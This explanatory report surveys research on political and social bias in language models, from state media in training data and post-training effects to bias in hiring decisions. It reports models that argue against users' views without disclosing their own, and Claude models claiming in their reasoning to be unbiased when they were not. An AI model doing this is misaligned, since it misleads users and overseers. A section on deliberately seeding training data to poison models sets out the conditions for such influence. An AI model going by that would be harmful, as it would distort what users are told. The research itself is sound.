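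Countries with a free press differ from the rest in many other ways. The six in the top category (Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania) are neighbours with similar political systems and plenty of public criticism of government. The six in the bottom category are India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. With so few countries at each end, another trait the northern European countries share, such as wealth or a habit of understatement, could produce part of the slope. The researchers call the result correlational.

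The slope could also reflect two effects of media freedom, only one of which comes from state control. Governments that control the press add praise and remove criticism. A competitive press may publish more bad news because readers want it, which would make answers in free countries' languages harsher.

### What the studies support together

The case for state influence depends on several results together, because each has weaknesses that the others address. Without the Llama experiment, the differences between languages could come from any feature of Chinese writing. That experiment used an obsolete model that nobody consults about politics, so the tests on commercial models are needed to connect the finding to systems people use. The cross-national pattern shows that China is not unique, and the search of CulturaX shows a concrete route by which government text can reach developers.

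Nobody has trained a commercial model without state media to see how its answers change. The experiment that showed causation used Llama, while the evidence of everyday effects comes from GPT and Claude, whose makers may filter their training text or correct its slant in ways the researchers could not see. The studies make it likely that state media contributes to the difference between Chinese and English answers, but they do not show how much of GPT-4o's 84% it explains.

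The account also explains only part of the slant described so far. It helps explain why American models are more favorable to Beijing in Chinese, but does much less to explain why DeepSeek takes China's side in English or why Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write flyers against Xi.

### The 2026 rerun on current models

Most of the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results online. Every current model they tested still showed the difference between Chinese and English answers, and the difference tended to be larger in the newer models. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable answers in their national language. The correlation was very strong, at −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but other differences between free and unfree countries could explain part of it.

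DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both English and Chinese. In a comparison of nine current models, it was the most favourable to China in each language.

The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases. *Memorization Evidence*, the team's page on this test, lists ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The scoring program now also searches the whole reply for the best-matching passage, which gives a longer reply more chances to match.

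Comparing phrases within each model avoids this problem, because the same rules applied to both kinds of phrase. As before, the models completed state phrases at least as often as general web text. The material and its apparent effects remain after two years of new models and safety work.

### Unintended influence and deliberate seeding

Officials wrote the scripted articles for newspaper readers. The articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that period. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on language models so far has been indirect and unintentional.

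Deliberate seeding, a form of data poisoning, would mean publishing text so that developers collect it and their models repeat it. In their reply to the referees, the researchers cited work in which poisoning less than 3% of the training data substantially changed a model's behaviour, and in which some attacks were feasible at around 0.01%. State-coordinated media made up 1.64% of Chinese documents, which falls between those figures. The comparison is loose because newspaper articles, unlike poisoned text, are not designed for their effect on a model.

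The researchers expect any institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in nearly the same words, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. A government that dominates the media in such a language may already meet all these conditions. It would gain less from a secret campaign than a government trying to change what models write in English, where its text would compete with far more text from other sources.

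The text alone will rarely show whether seeding was deliberate, because the same article could serve both human readers and web crawlers. Stronger evidence would be an official instruction or contract, or a network of sites that publishes in bulk and has almost no visitors. An investigator would still have to show that the text entered a model's training data and changed its answers. A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a page it has just found through web search without having been trained on that page, so tests like NewsGuard's cannot identify seeded training text by themselves. The six studies did not look for evidence of intent, so they neither establish nor rule out deliberate seeding.

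Waight and colleagues warn that their findings give governments a reason to try to influence models through their training data, and they urge developers to examine training text more carefully in every language. Blocking official websites would achieve little, since about 88% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from sites that the researchers could not identify as government or news outlets.

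## What the developer's later training adds

Waight and colleagues varied a model's training text and gave every version the same post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, instead took models that had finished pretraining and measured what the developer's post-training changed. They conclude that preferences between countries originate in post-training, not pretraining.

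### Seven models before and after post-training

The researchers tested open-weight models from seven developers, three Western and four Chinese, that had each released both a base model and a chat model. They wrote 79 short accounts of conflicts between two unnamed countries, covering 13 kinds of dispute. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A claims a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers replaced A and B with 28 pairs of countries and gave the scenarios to every model in English, French and Chinese.

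The researchers asked the models which country in each conflict acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second. If it picks China both times, it is probably reacting to something other than the country, such as a word in the question. The models answered with a letter, and the researchers calculated each preference in log-odds, averaged over both orders in which the countries could be listed.

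The researchers therefore kept only scenarios in which the preference reversed between the two questions in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. This left 31 of the 79 scenarios. With a 50% threshold, which kept 75, the effects were in the same direction.

These are the scores under English prompts, where a positive number favours China:

| Model (developer) | Base model | Chat model | Change |
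|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

(The approximate figures follow from the range and average that the paper reports. Small mismatches are due to rounding.)

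Six of the seven base models, all but GLM, were near neutral. After post-training, three of the four Chinese models had moved toward China and all three Western models had moved away from it.

Qwen changed the most. Its base model's odds of siding with China were 0.86 to 1, which is not statistically distinguishable from even, while its chat model's odds were about 18 to 1. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21 (log-odds rose from −0.15 to 2.91). The paper's abstract reports this as an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds after post-training.

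Qwen's preference was about as strong on routine disputes, such as maritime boundaries, as on politically charged ones, such as sovereignty. It was much stronger against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78). When the researchers tried invented countries, Qwen most favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. It had no facts about either, so it must have been responding to the names. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its preference from about 22:1 to about 4:1 on the first question.

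When Qwen was asked to give its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its score fell to +0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1. The letters it actually chose barely favoured China, because it tended to pick the second option whichever country was there. The odds of 18 to 1 on an immediate answer are therefore a poor guide to how often Qwen would side with China in a written judgement.

### How well the evidence supports the claim

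If each of the seven models were equally likely to move either way, six or more would move in the predicted direction 8 times in 128. Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this to 16 in 128, or p = 0.125. This sign test ignores how far each model moved. A t-test, which takes this into account, gives p = 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The t-test relies on two models whose base scores are doubtful. GLM's base model had far stronger preferences between countries than the other base models did, and the researchers suspect that it had already been trained on instruction-style examples. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score describes a tiny fraction of what the model would have written. The p-value rises to about 0.07 without GLM, about 0.08 without Mistral, and about 0.17 without either.

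"Near neutral" also understates the bias a little. All six of those base models leaned slightly against China, and Mistral's score amounts to odds of 2 to 1.

A bigger weakness is that, for the Western models, "the direction of the developer's country" meant only a move away from China. Under English prompts, the chat model from Mistral, a French company, also disfavoured France (−1.46). The Western chat models leaned against China least when it was compared with the United States, and most when it was compared with Indonesia, Canada or Australia. If Meta and Google had trained their models to favour America, the lean against China should have been among the strongest in the American comparison. These results would fit equally well with post-training that made models less favourable to powerful countries.

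Among the Chinese models, Yi became less favourable to China, and GLM and Baichuan ended close to neutral. Qwen is the only chat model that clearly favours its developer's country. All seven models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger commercial ones may behave differently. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Chinese developers have the strongest reasons to intervene.

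The paper's full title adds that the language of the prompt amplifies the bias. When the prompts were in Chinese, five of the seven chat models moved toward China, and the average change across all seven was about +0.5. But the base models also moved, by about +0.3 on average, and the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.66).

The base models' results deserve more attention than the paper gives them. All seven favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Post-training cannot be the reason, except perhaps for GLM, because these models had not been through it. The effect is small, multiplying the odds by about 1.4, and Claude's translations of the scenarios may have contributed to it. Still, this is what one would expect if Chinese training text is more favourable to China, so the paper contains some evidence that "the data"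 is a cause, although its title rules that out.

Mistral's chat model, the only French model in the study, is the strongest example of a language effect. Its score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. Part of the change may come from the model being more likely to answer when prompted in French, where it gave the answer letters a combined probability of 60%, compared with 9% in English.

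### How both findings can be true

Waight and colleagues showed that training text matters when post-training is held constant. Bladon and Bent kept the training text the same and showed that post-training matters too. Neither study can rule out an effect from the stage it held constant.

The studies also measured different things. A model trained on many articles that call China a democracy may well repeat the claim, but those articles would probably not lead it to blame Japan for shooting down an aircraft.

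A base model's neutral score is hard to interpret because the model continues text, and its training text contains many voices. Suppose half the relevant documents favour China by 20 to 1 and the other half favour its opponents by 20 to 1. A base model that cannot identify which kind of document it is continuing will average the two and score 0. If post-training then teaches it to write like the first kind, its score rises to ln 20, or about +3. The model has learned nothing new about China, and post-training has brought out a preference that was already in the training text. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though they think Qwen's results lean toward post-training having created the preference.

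Post-training can also suppress a preference. GLM's chat model was almost neutral when it had to answer immediately (−0.10), but it leaned heavily against China after writing out its reasoning (−2.47). The researchers suggest that post-training changed the first word of GLM's answer but not its underlying preference.

There is good evidence that post-training can change a model's political stance without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two general-purpose collections of example answers: WildChat, which contains real ChatGPT conversations, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share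 but raised the share supporting immigration by 15 points. The researchers think WildChat made models more neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers, tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who used either collection to make a model more helpful would also have changed its stance on immigration.

The effects of post-training on a model's political views also seem to carry across languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports that training two small models toward the left or the right shifted their opinions in all five languages tested. This may help explain why DeepSeek's answers favour China in English as well as in Chinese.

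On domestic politics, however, the slant seems to exist before post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data and the versions saved between stages. They scored each version on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, mostly to the left, though on two issues its lean was not statistically significant.

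Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo's main pretraining collection and by 6.3 to 1 in the examples for the first stage of post-training. The positions in the documents closely matched the model's own, with a correlation of 0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after that first stage, but each correlation is based on only eight issues. The collections also lean the same way, so a close match with one does not establish which one the model learned from.

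These results need not conflict with Bladon and Bent's. If most documents in the training text agree on an issue, averaging them leaves a clear lean, and this may be the case for environmental protection. Documents about disputes between countries may cancel each other out until post-training favours one kind of document.

Another possibility is that post-training mainly adds preferences that depend on how a question is worded. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo 3 to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and checked whether it kept the same favourite answer when they put the question in an everyday setting. Between the base model and the final one, the share of questions where it kept its favourite rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, while the share where it lost its favourite rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. These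 choices were not political, and Qwen still favoured China in three rewordings of the question. But Qwen's score dropped when it explained its reasoning, which suggests that part of its preference depends on the format.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models on its own instruction examples and, separately, on the other's, which gave four combinations. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to stay close to a number mentioned in the question. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their instruction examples. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. Political slant may behave differently, since developers have more reason to adjust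 it.

A political version would start with two base models that differ only in their training text, one with Chinese state-coordinated media and one without. Researchers would give one copy of each model a Chinese developer's post-training and another copy an American developer's, then repeat everything with different random seeds. If the Chinese post-training creates a preference for China, both base models should acquire it to about the same degree. If it only brings out what the training text contained, the model trained on state media should acquire a much stronger preference. If the training text has an effect by itself, that model should also favour China more than the other after the American post-training.

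The researchers would also need a test that suits both base and chat models. As well as asking for a letter, they could give each model the same half-finished news report to continue, then judge which country the continuation favours.

Testing after each step of post-training would narrow down the cause further. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) did this for a non-political bias toward harmless options in OLMo 3.1. The bias rose sharply when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse chat replies. A related model that went through the same steps, but with pairs that compared reasoning, did not acquire the bias, so the content of the examples seems to have mattered more than the training method.

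Pretraining two large models for this purpose would be expensive, and Bladon and Bent note that developers disclose too little about their post-training for researchers to separate its parts. A cheaper test would use models like those that Bhatia and colleagues made by training Qwen base models on WildChat and Alpaca. If these models also favored China in the conflict scenarios, Alibaba's post-training could not be the only source of the preference. If they stayed neutral, Alibaba's post-training would become the most likely source.

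### When developers change a chatbot's politics

Some developers have openly changed a model's political answers. The American company Perplexity gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 further post-training to remove what it called Chinese Communist Party censorship. According to The Decoder, the company collected questions on topics censored in China, together with factual answers. The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages and reports that the model's reasoning ability did not suffer. So a developer can change these answers without repeating pretraining. But because Perplexity supplied the facts, this case doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 already contained them.

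Meta tried to move its models away from the left. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it blames the leftward lean of leading models on the training data available on the internet. It reports that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and refused less than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7%. It does not explain which changes in training produced these results. Experts told Axios that the effort looked more like an attempt to please the political right than to be neutral. Meta also reports that fewer than 1% of refusals on debated topics were unequal. But in the Oversight Board's later test, the only authorities Llama 4 refused to criticise were those of restrictive countries, which suggests that balance on the disputes a developer measures may not extend to others.

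The best-documented changes to Grok were to its system prompt. PolitiFact reports that in February 2025 users found someone had changed Grok so that it would not name Elon Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. The 14 May change that made Grok talk about South Africa was also deliberate, though xAI called it unauthorised. Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification* quotes the company's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

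In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education group CivAI, told Fortune that Grok's apparent shift to the right came after this change. Grok also posted antisemitic messages that month. xAI blamed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, but the programmer Simon Willison noted that this text does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. Outsiders therefore can't rely on the published prompts to know what instructions Grok has received.

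Grok 4 also showed a political behavior that xAI described as a problem and tried to fix. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. In the statement that Willison quotes, xAI says it changed the prompts, including a new line that told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

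Web search may still affect Grok's politics. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University published a test covering nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. They told models to choose one candidate to vote for, without hedging. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The researchers accessed the models through the companies' services for software developers. The consumer apps declined to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see.

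Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok drew partly on conservative sources and that some of its requests contained extra instructions hidden from users. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so it is unclear whether its preference for Republicans came from the model itself, the hidden instructions or the pages it found.

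## Whether a bias in the model carries into its decisions

When Grok and GPT-6.1 Sol chose candidates in the American midterm elections, the decision was political. Most decisions that employers and officials give to models are about something else, such as whether to interview an engineer. A bias can affect those decisions only indirectly, and it may weaken or strengthen in the process.

### From an association to a decision

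Suppose a model has learned from its training text to associate a country with corruption and poor workmanship. An employer has the model rate job applications from 0 to 100, and one applicant studied in that country. The association may lower the applicant's score, possibly below the employer's cut-off for an interview.

The bias may also have no effect on the score. The employer's instructions can limit the model to listed criteria, post-training may have taught it not to judge people by nationality, and strong evidence in the file, such as a work sample, leaves the model less to infer.

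If the score does change, the cut-off determines how much that matters. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the employer interviews everyone above the mark that 10% of fairly scored applicants reach. That mark is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If the model marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation, its members need a fair score of 1.38 to pass, and about 8.4% of them have one. If it marks them down by half a standard deviation, they need 1.78, and only 3.7% pass. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives:

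| Share of fairly scored applicants who pass | Marked down by 0.1 standard deviations | Marked down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 30.9% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.24% |

When a model lowers a group's scores by a fixed amount, the group loses a larger share of its interviews if the cut-off is stricter. Lowering the scores by a tenth of a standard deviation loses the group 8% of its interviews when half of applicants pass, but 24% when one in a hundred does. Comparing only the average scores would show the same small difference in both cases.

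Repeated use can increase the effect. If applicants must pass two separately scored rounds with a 10% cut-off, members of the group pass each round at about 84% of the usual rate and both rounds at about 70% of the usual rate. Applicants can normally try another employer whose managers have different prejudices, but this helps less if that employer uses the same model.

### Early tests of bias transfer

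Researchers long measured bias inside a model and assumed it would predict bias in the tasks people used the model for. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Word embeddings are an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. A standard association test checks, for example, whether male words are closer to career words and female words closer to family words.

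The researchers strengthened or weakened such associations in hundreds of models, then used the embeddings in programs that identified whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. In most conditions, scores on the association test either did not correlate with bias in the programs' errors or correlated negatively.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the assumption the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on labelled examples of one task. Reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did not reliably help afterwards, and improving the task's own examples was more promising. But pretraining still played a role, because simple changes to how often words appeared together in the task's examples did not work on a pretrained model. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues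 (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had been more hopeful about reducing bias before fine-tuning.

These studies were about social stereotypes, but Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) examined political slant in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, or posts from left- or right-leaning Reddit forums. Most versions moved only slightly on the Political Compass, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved the model's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 to 10.

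The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the same examples of hate speech and, separately, of misinformation. On one of their two hate-speech datasets, overall accuracy barely differed, ranging from 88.3% to 88.8%. The scores differed more when they separated the hate speech by its target:

| Text added in pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
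| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better when the targets were white. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning versions were also better at detecting hate speech against men, but this was true only of the one trained on news. The one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did worst of all the versions on that group. In the misinformation task, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, while right-leaning versions did the opposite.

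Only the partisan text differed between versions, so this is good evidence that such text can change a model's decisions. It is weaker evidence that the model's political position was responsible, because left-leaning and right-leaning forums also discuss different subjects and use different slang. A model may detect attacks on a group better because it knows the vocabulary.

### Why the early studies disagreed

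Researchers often compared one bias inside the model with a different bias in the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with association tests built from the words in the tasks. The correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the task was then moderate to high for the pronoun task, but still weak or absent for hate speech. Comparing mismatched biases therefore explains some of the earlier failures to find a correlation, but not all of them.

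The choice of test sentences also affects how strong the link appears. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When the internal measure came from another dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour (*r*² = 0.025). A shared dataset can exaggerate a link because its peculiarities affect both measurements, though mismatched datasets can also hide a real one.

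*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites evidence that associations in a model's written answers predict biased behaviour better than measures of its internal numbers do.

Finally, many of the early studies fine-tuned their models. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can overwrite an old bias or add a new one from the task's examples. Today most users adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

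### Bias under prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured bias the same way before and after prompting. They tested four chat models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B) on 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. They first compared the probabilities a model gave to the two occupations as the next words, then asked it to choose between them in a multiple-choice question. An occupation's bias was the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one.

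Across 40 occupations, the biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a question-answering benchmark covering other social groups, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias persisted, but the bias may still have shrunk. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. This nearly happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under a plain prompt while the pattern stayed much the same.

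Evidence in the sentence made an even larger difference. The prompted Llama 3 8B's association between gender and occupation affected its answers more when the grammar left open whom the pronoun referred to. Its average bias was 48.7% in those sentences, compared with 7.3% in sentences where the grammar made the answer clear. (The paper reports exactly the same prompted results for Mistral 7B, probably because of a copying error.)

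Instructions were less dependable. Having the model reason with neutral placeholders before it saw the original words reduced Llama 3 8B's average bias to 5.7%, but left a strong correlation in the other three models. Other prompts that asked Llama to reconsider its answers slightly increased its bias.

Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. Their two tests also used the same sentences and nearly the same question, so the correlation between their results is unsurprising.

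Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, compared two tests that had much less in common and found almost no link between their results. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. In one test, eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points among the kinds of university or school that a person with a given surname might have attended. Every model gave high-status institutions more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 6 points (GPT-5.4 Nano, not statistically significant) to 62 (Gemini).

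The models then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. For five models, including Gemini, scores for elite and common surnames differed by no more than 0.10 standard deviations, a margin the author had set in advance. The estimates for two others were too imprecise to tell, and Llama 4 Maverick slightly favoured elite names. The strength of the association and the effect on decisions correlated at only 0.20, but eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

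The limit of 0.10 standard deviations is fairly loose. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, an effect that size would cut a group's selection rate from 10% to 8.4%. The estimates for the five models were much smaller, and the largest would cut the rate only to about 9.5%.

The design also left little room for surnames to affect the results, because each file contained four kinds of relevant evidence and the main test specified how much weight to give each one. An employer who pastes in a résumé and asks for a rating leaves the model far more discretion. Even so, Qwen 3.7 Max gave candidates lower scores when their files included any surname than when they included none. A test of status associations would not have predicted this effect.

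### Changing the bias and measuring the decisions

A correlation between a model's biased associations and its biased decisions doesn't show that one causes the other. Both may come from something else, such as the model's size or shared wording in the tests used to measure them. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing an association, keeping the task the same, and checking whether the decisions change, as long as the intervention doesn't alter anything else that could affect those decisions.

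In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained three small chat models to reduce gender stereotypes about money. One question was "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The stereotype gap is the difference between the probabilities a model gives the two answers, scaled to add up to 1. A model that gives "women" 0.78 and "men" 0.22 has a gap of 0.56.

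Their training objective lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the other answer, penalised the squared difference between the two, and kept the model's behaviour on neutral questions close to the original. The penalty on the difference prevented overcorrection. When the researchers tried a method without it, Gemma 2 gave almost all the probability to the other answer.

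They then fine-tuned the original and retrained models to make predictions from personal records, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The last column shows the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom each model predicted to earn more than $50,000.

| Model | Stereotype gap, before → after | Gap in income predictions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 |
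| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 |

Retraining removed 85% to 93% of the stereotype gap but only 2% to 3% of the gap in income predictions. Much of the gap in predictions comes from the records, in which more men than women earn above $50,000. A model that learns to predict these records accurately will reproduce that difference whether or not it contains stereotypes.

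Arzaghi and colleagues tested three models on three datasets with three measures of fairness, making 27 comparisons. Retraining improved fairness in 23 of them without a significant loss of accuracy. Three of the four exceptions were on a small dataset about credit risk, where Llama's gap between men and women in favourable predictions rose from 0.050 to 0.118. The researchers conclude that their experiments do not establish a "direct or monotonic" relationship between stereotypes in the model and fairness in the task.

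For two of the three measures, eight of nine comparisons improved. A one-sided sign test gives p = 0.019, but it assumes the nine comparisons are independent, and they share three models and three datasets. The main comparison also lacks a model similarly retrained on unrelated material, so retraining itself may account for some of the improvement. The experiment supports a small causal effect of stereotypes on decisions, but it gives little reason to expect that removing stereotypes will remove most unequal outcomes.

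Researchers can also change the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation below 0.6 between bias in five small models' reasoning and bias in their answers. Inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt generally reduced biased answers, and inserting biased reasoning increased them, so reasoning can affect answers even when their biases are only moderately correlated. However, the study counted every wrong answer as biased, so the inserted reasoning may have worked partly by helping the models understand the question.

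### Political positions in classification and advice

Two studies from 2026 changed the political slant of chat models and found weak or no effects on their decisions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models adopt political roles, such as libertarian left or authoritarian right, while they detected hate speech. The role mattered much less than the model's size or the group the hate speech targeted. But a role given in a prompt may not have the same effect as a slant learned in training, which Feng and colleagues tested.

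*The Neutral Mask* (2026) strengthened internal features linked to partisan text in a base model and its chat version. The base model wrote dismissively about diversity programmes or promoted them, depending on the feature. The chat model's internal partisan score moved just as much, but its text stayed balanced. In this case, post-training seems to have stopped a slant inside the model from affecting what it wrote.

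A slant may still influence the model's advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 questions with no correct answer, 50 of them about public policy. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they asked it either to argue for one side or to help a user think the question through when the user already leaned one way.

Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the model itself had chosen. Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user agrees with the model and −1 when the user disagrees. The average, +1, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 2, measures the influence of the user's.

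When asked to argue for a side, all six models argued at nearly full strength, whichever side they had chosen themselves. They differed when a user wanted help with a policy question. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8 and Ministral mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Many audits request the same help for both sides, which would have missed these differences.

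Across all subjects, replies attacked the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's, and 16% of the time when it agreed. In 85% of the replies that attacked the user's position, the model did not disclose its own view. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) also found undisclosed influence in practical answers, including from a model's preference for its developer. When Claude models made rough numerical estimates, they wrote in their reasoning that they were being unbiased, although they were not. A manager who relied on such an estimate would bring the bias into a decision without seeing the model express an opinion.

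Pradhan and colleagues also looked for the cause in the three open-weight models. They found a pattern of internal activity that depended on whether a request matched the model's own position. Pushing this activity against the model's position moved Qwen's average score from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, but Muse Glimmer's barely changed. An equally strong push in a random direction had little effect, and none of the three models became noticeably worse at arguing for a side on request.

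So this internal signal can change a model's advice, but it may not normally determine it. Deleting the signal instead of reversing it left the advice unchanged, perhaps because the model stores the same information elsewhere. The strongest push also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong moved its advice in the same direction and left 96% of replies usable.

The test conditions made a large effect more likely, because the questions had no correct answer and there was no decisive evidence to outweigh the models' own positions. A job application usually contains such evidence, so a political slant that changes advice about student debt may have much less influence on who gets an interview.

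## Hiring, pay and promotion decisions

Economists have long used paired-résumé audits to test hiring decisions for bias. Researchers send the same employer two applications that differ in only one cue, usually the applicant's name, and record which applicants hear back. A single pair proves little, because the employer may have filled the job before the second application arrived or overlooked one of them. Over thousands of pairs, such accidents should affect both groups equally, so any remaining difference in callback rates is an effect of the name. This difference, measured in percentage points, is called the callback gap.

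Researchers who audit language models this way have mostly varied race and gender. Their results are also evidence about where bias comes from, since a model that only copied its training text might be expected to repeat employers' old prejudices.

### What human employers do

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit in 2004, after sending applications from invented people to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), applicants with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants in either group heard back.

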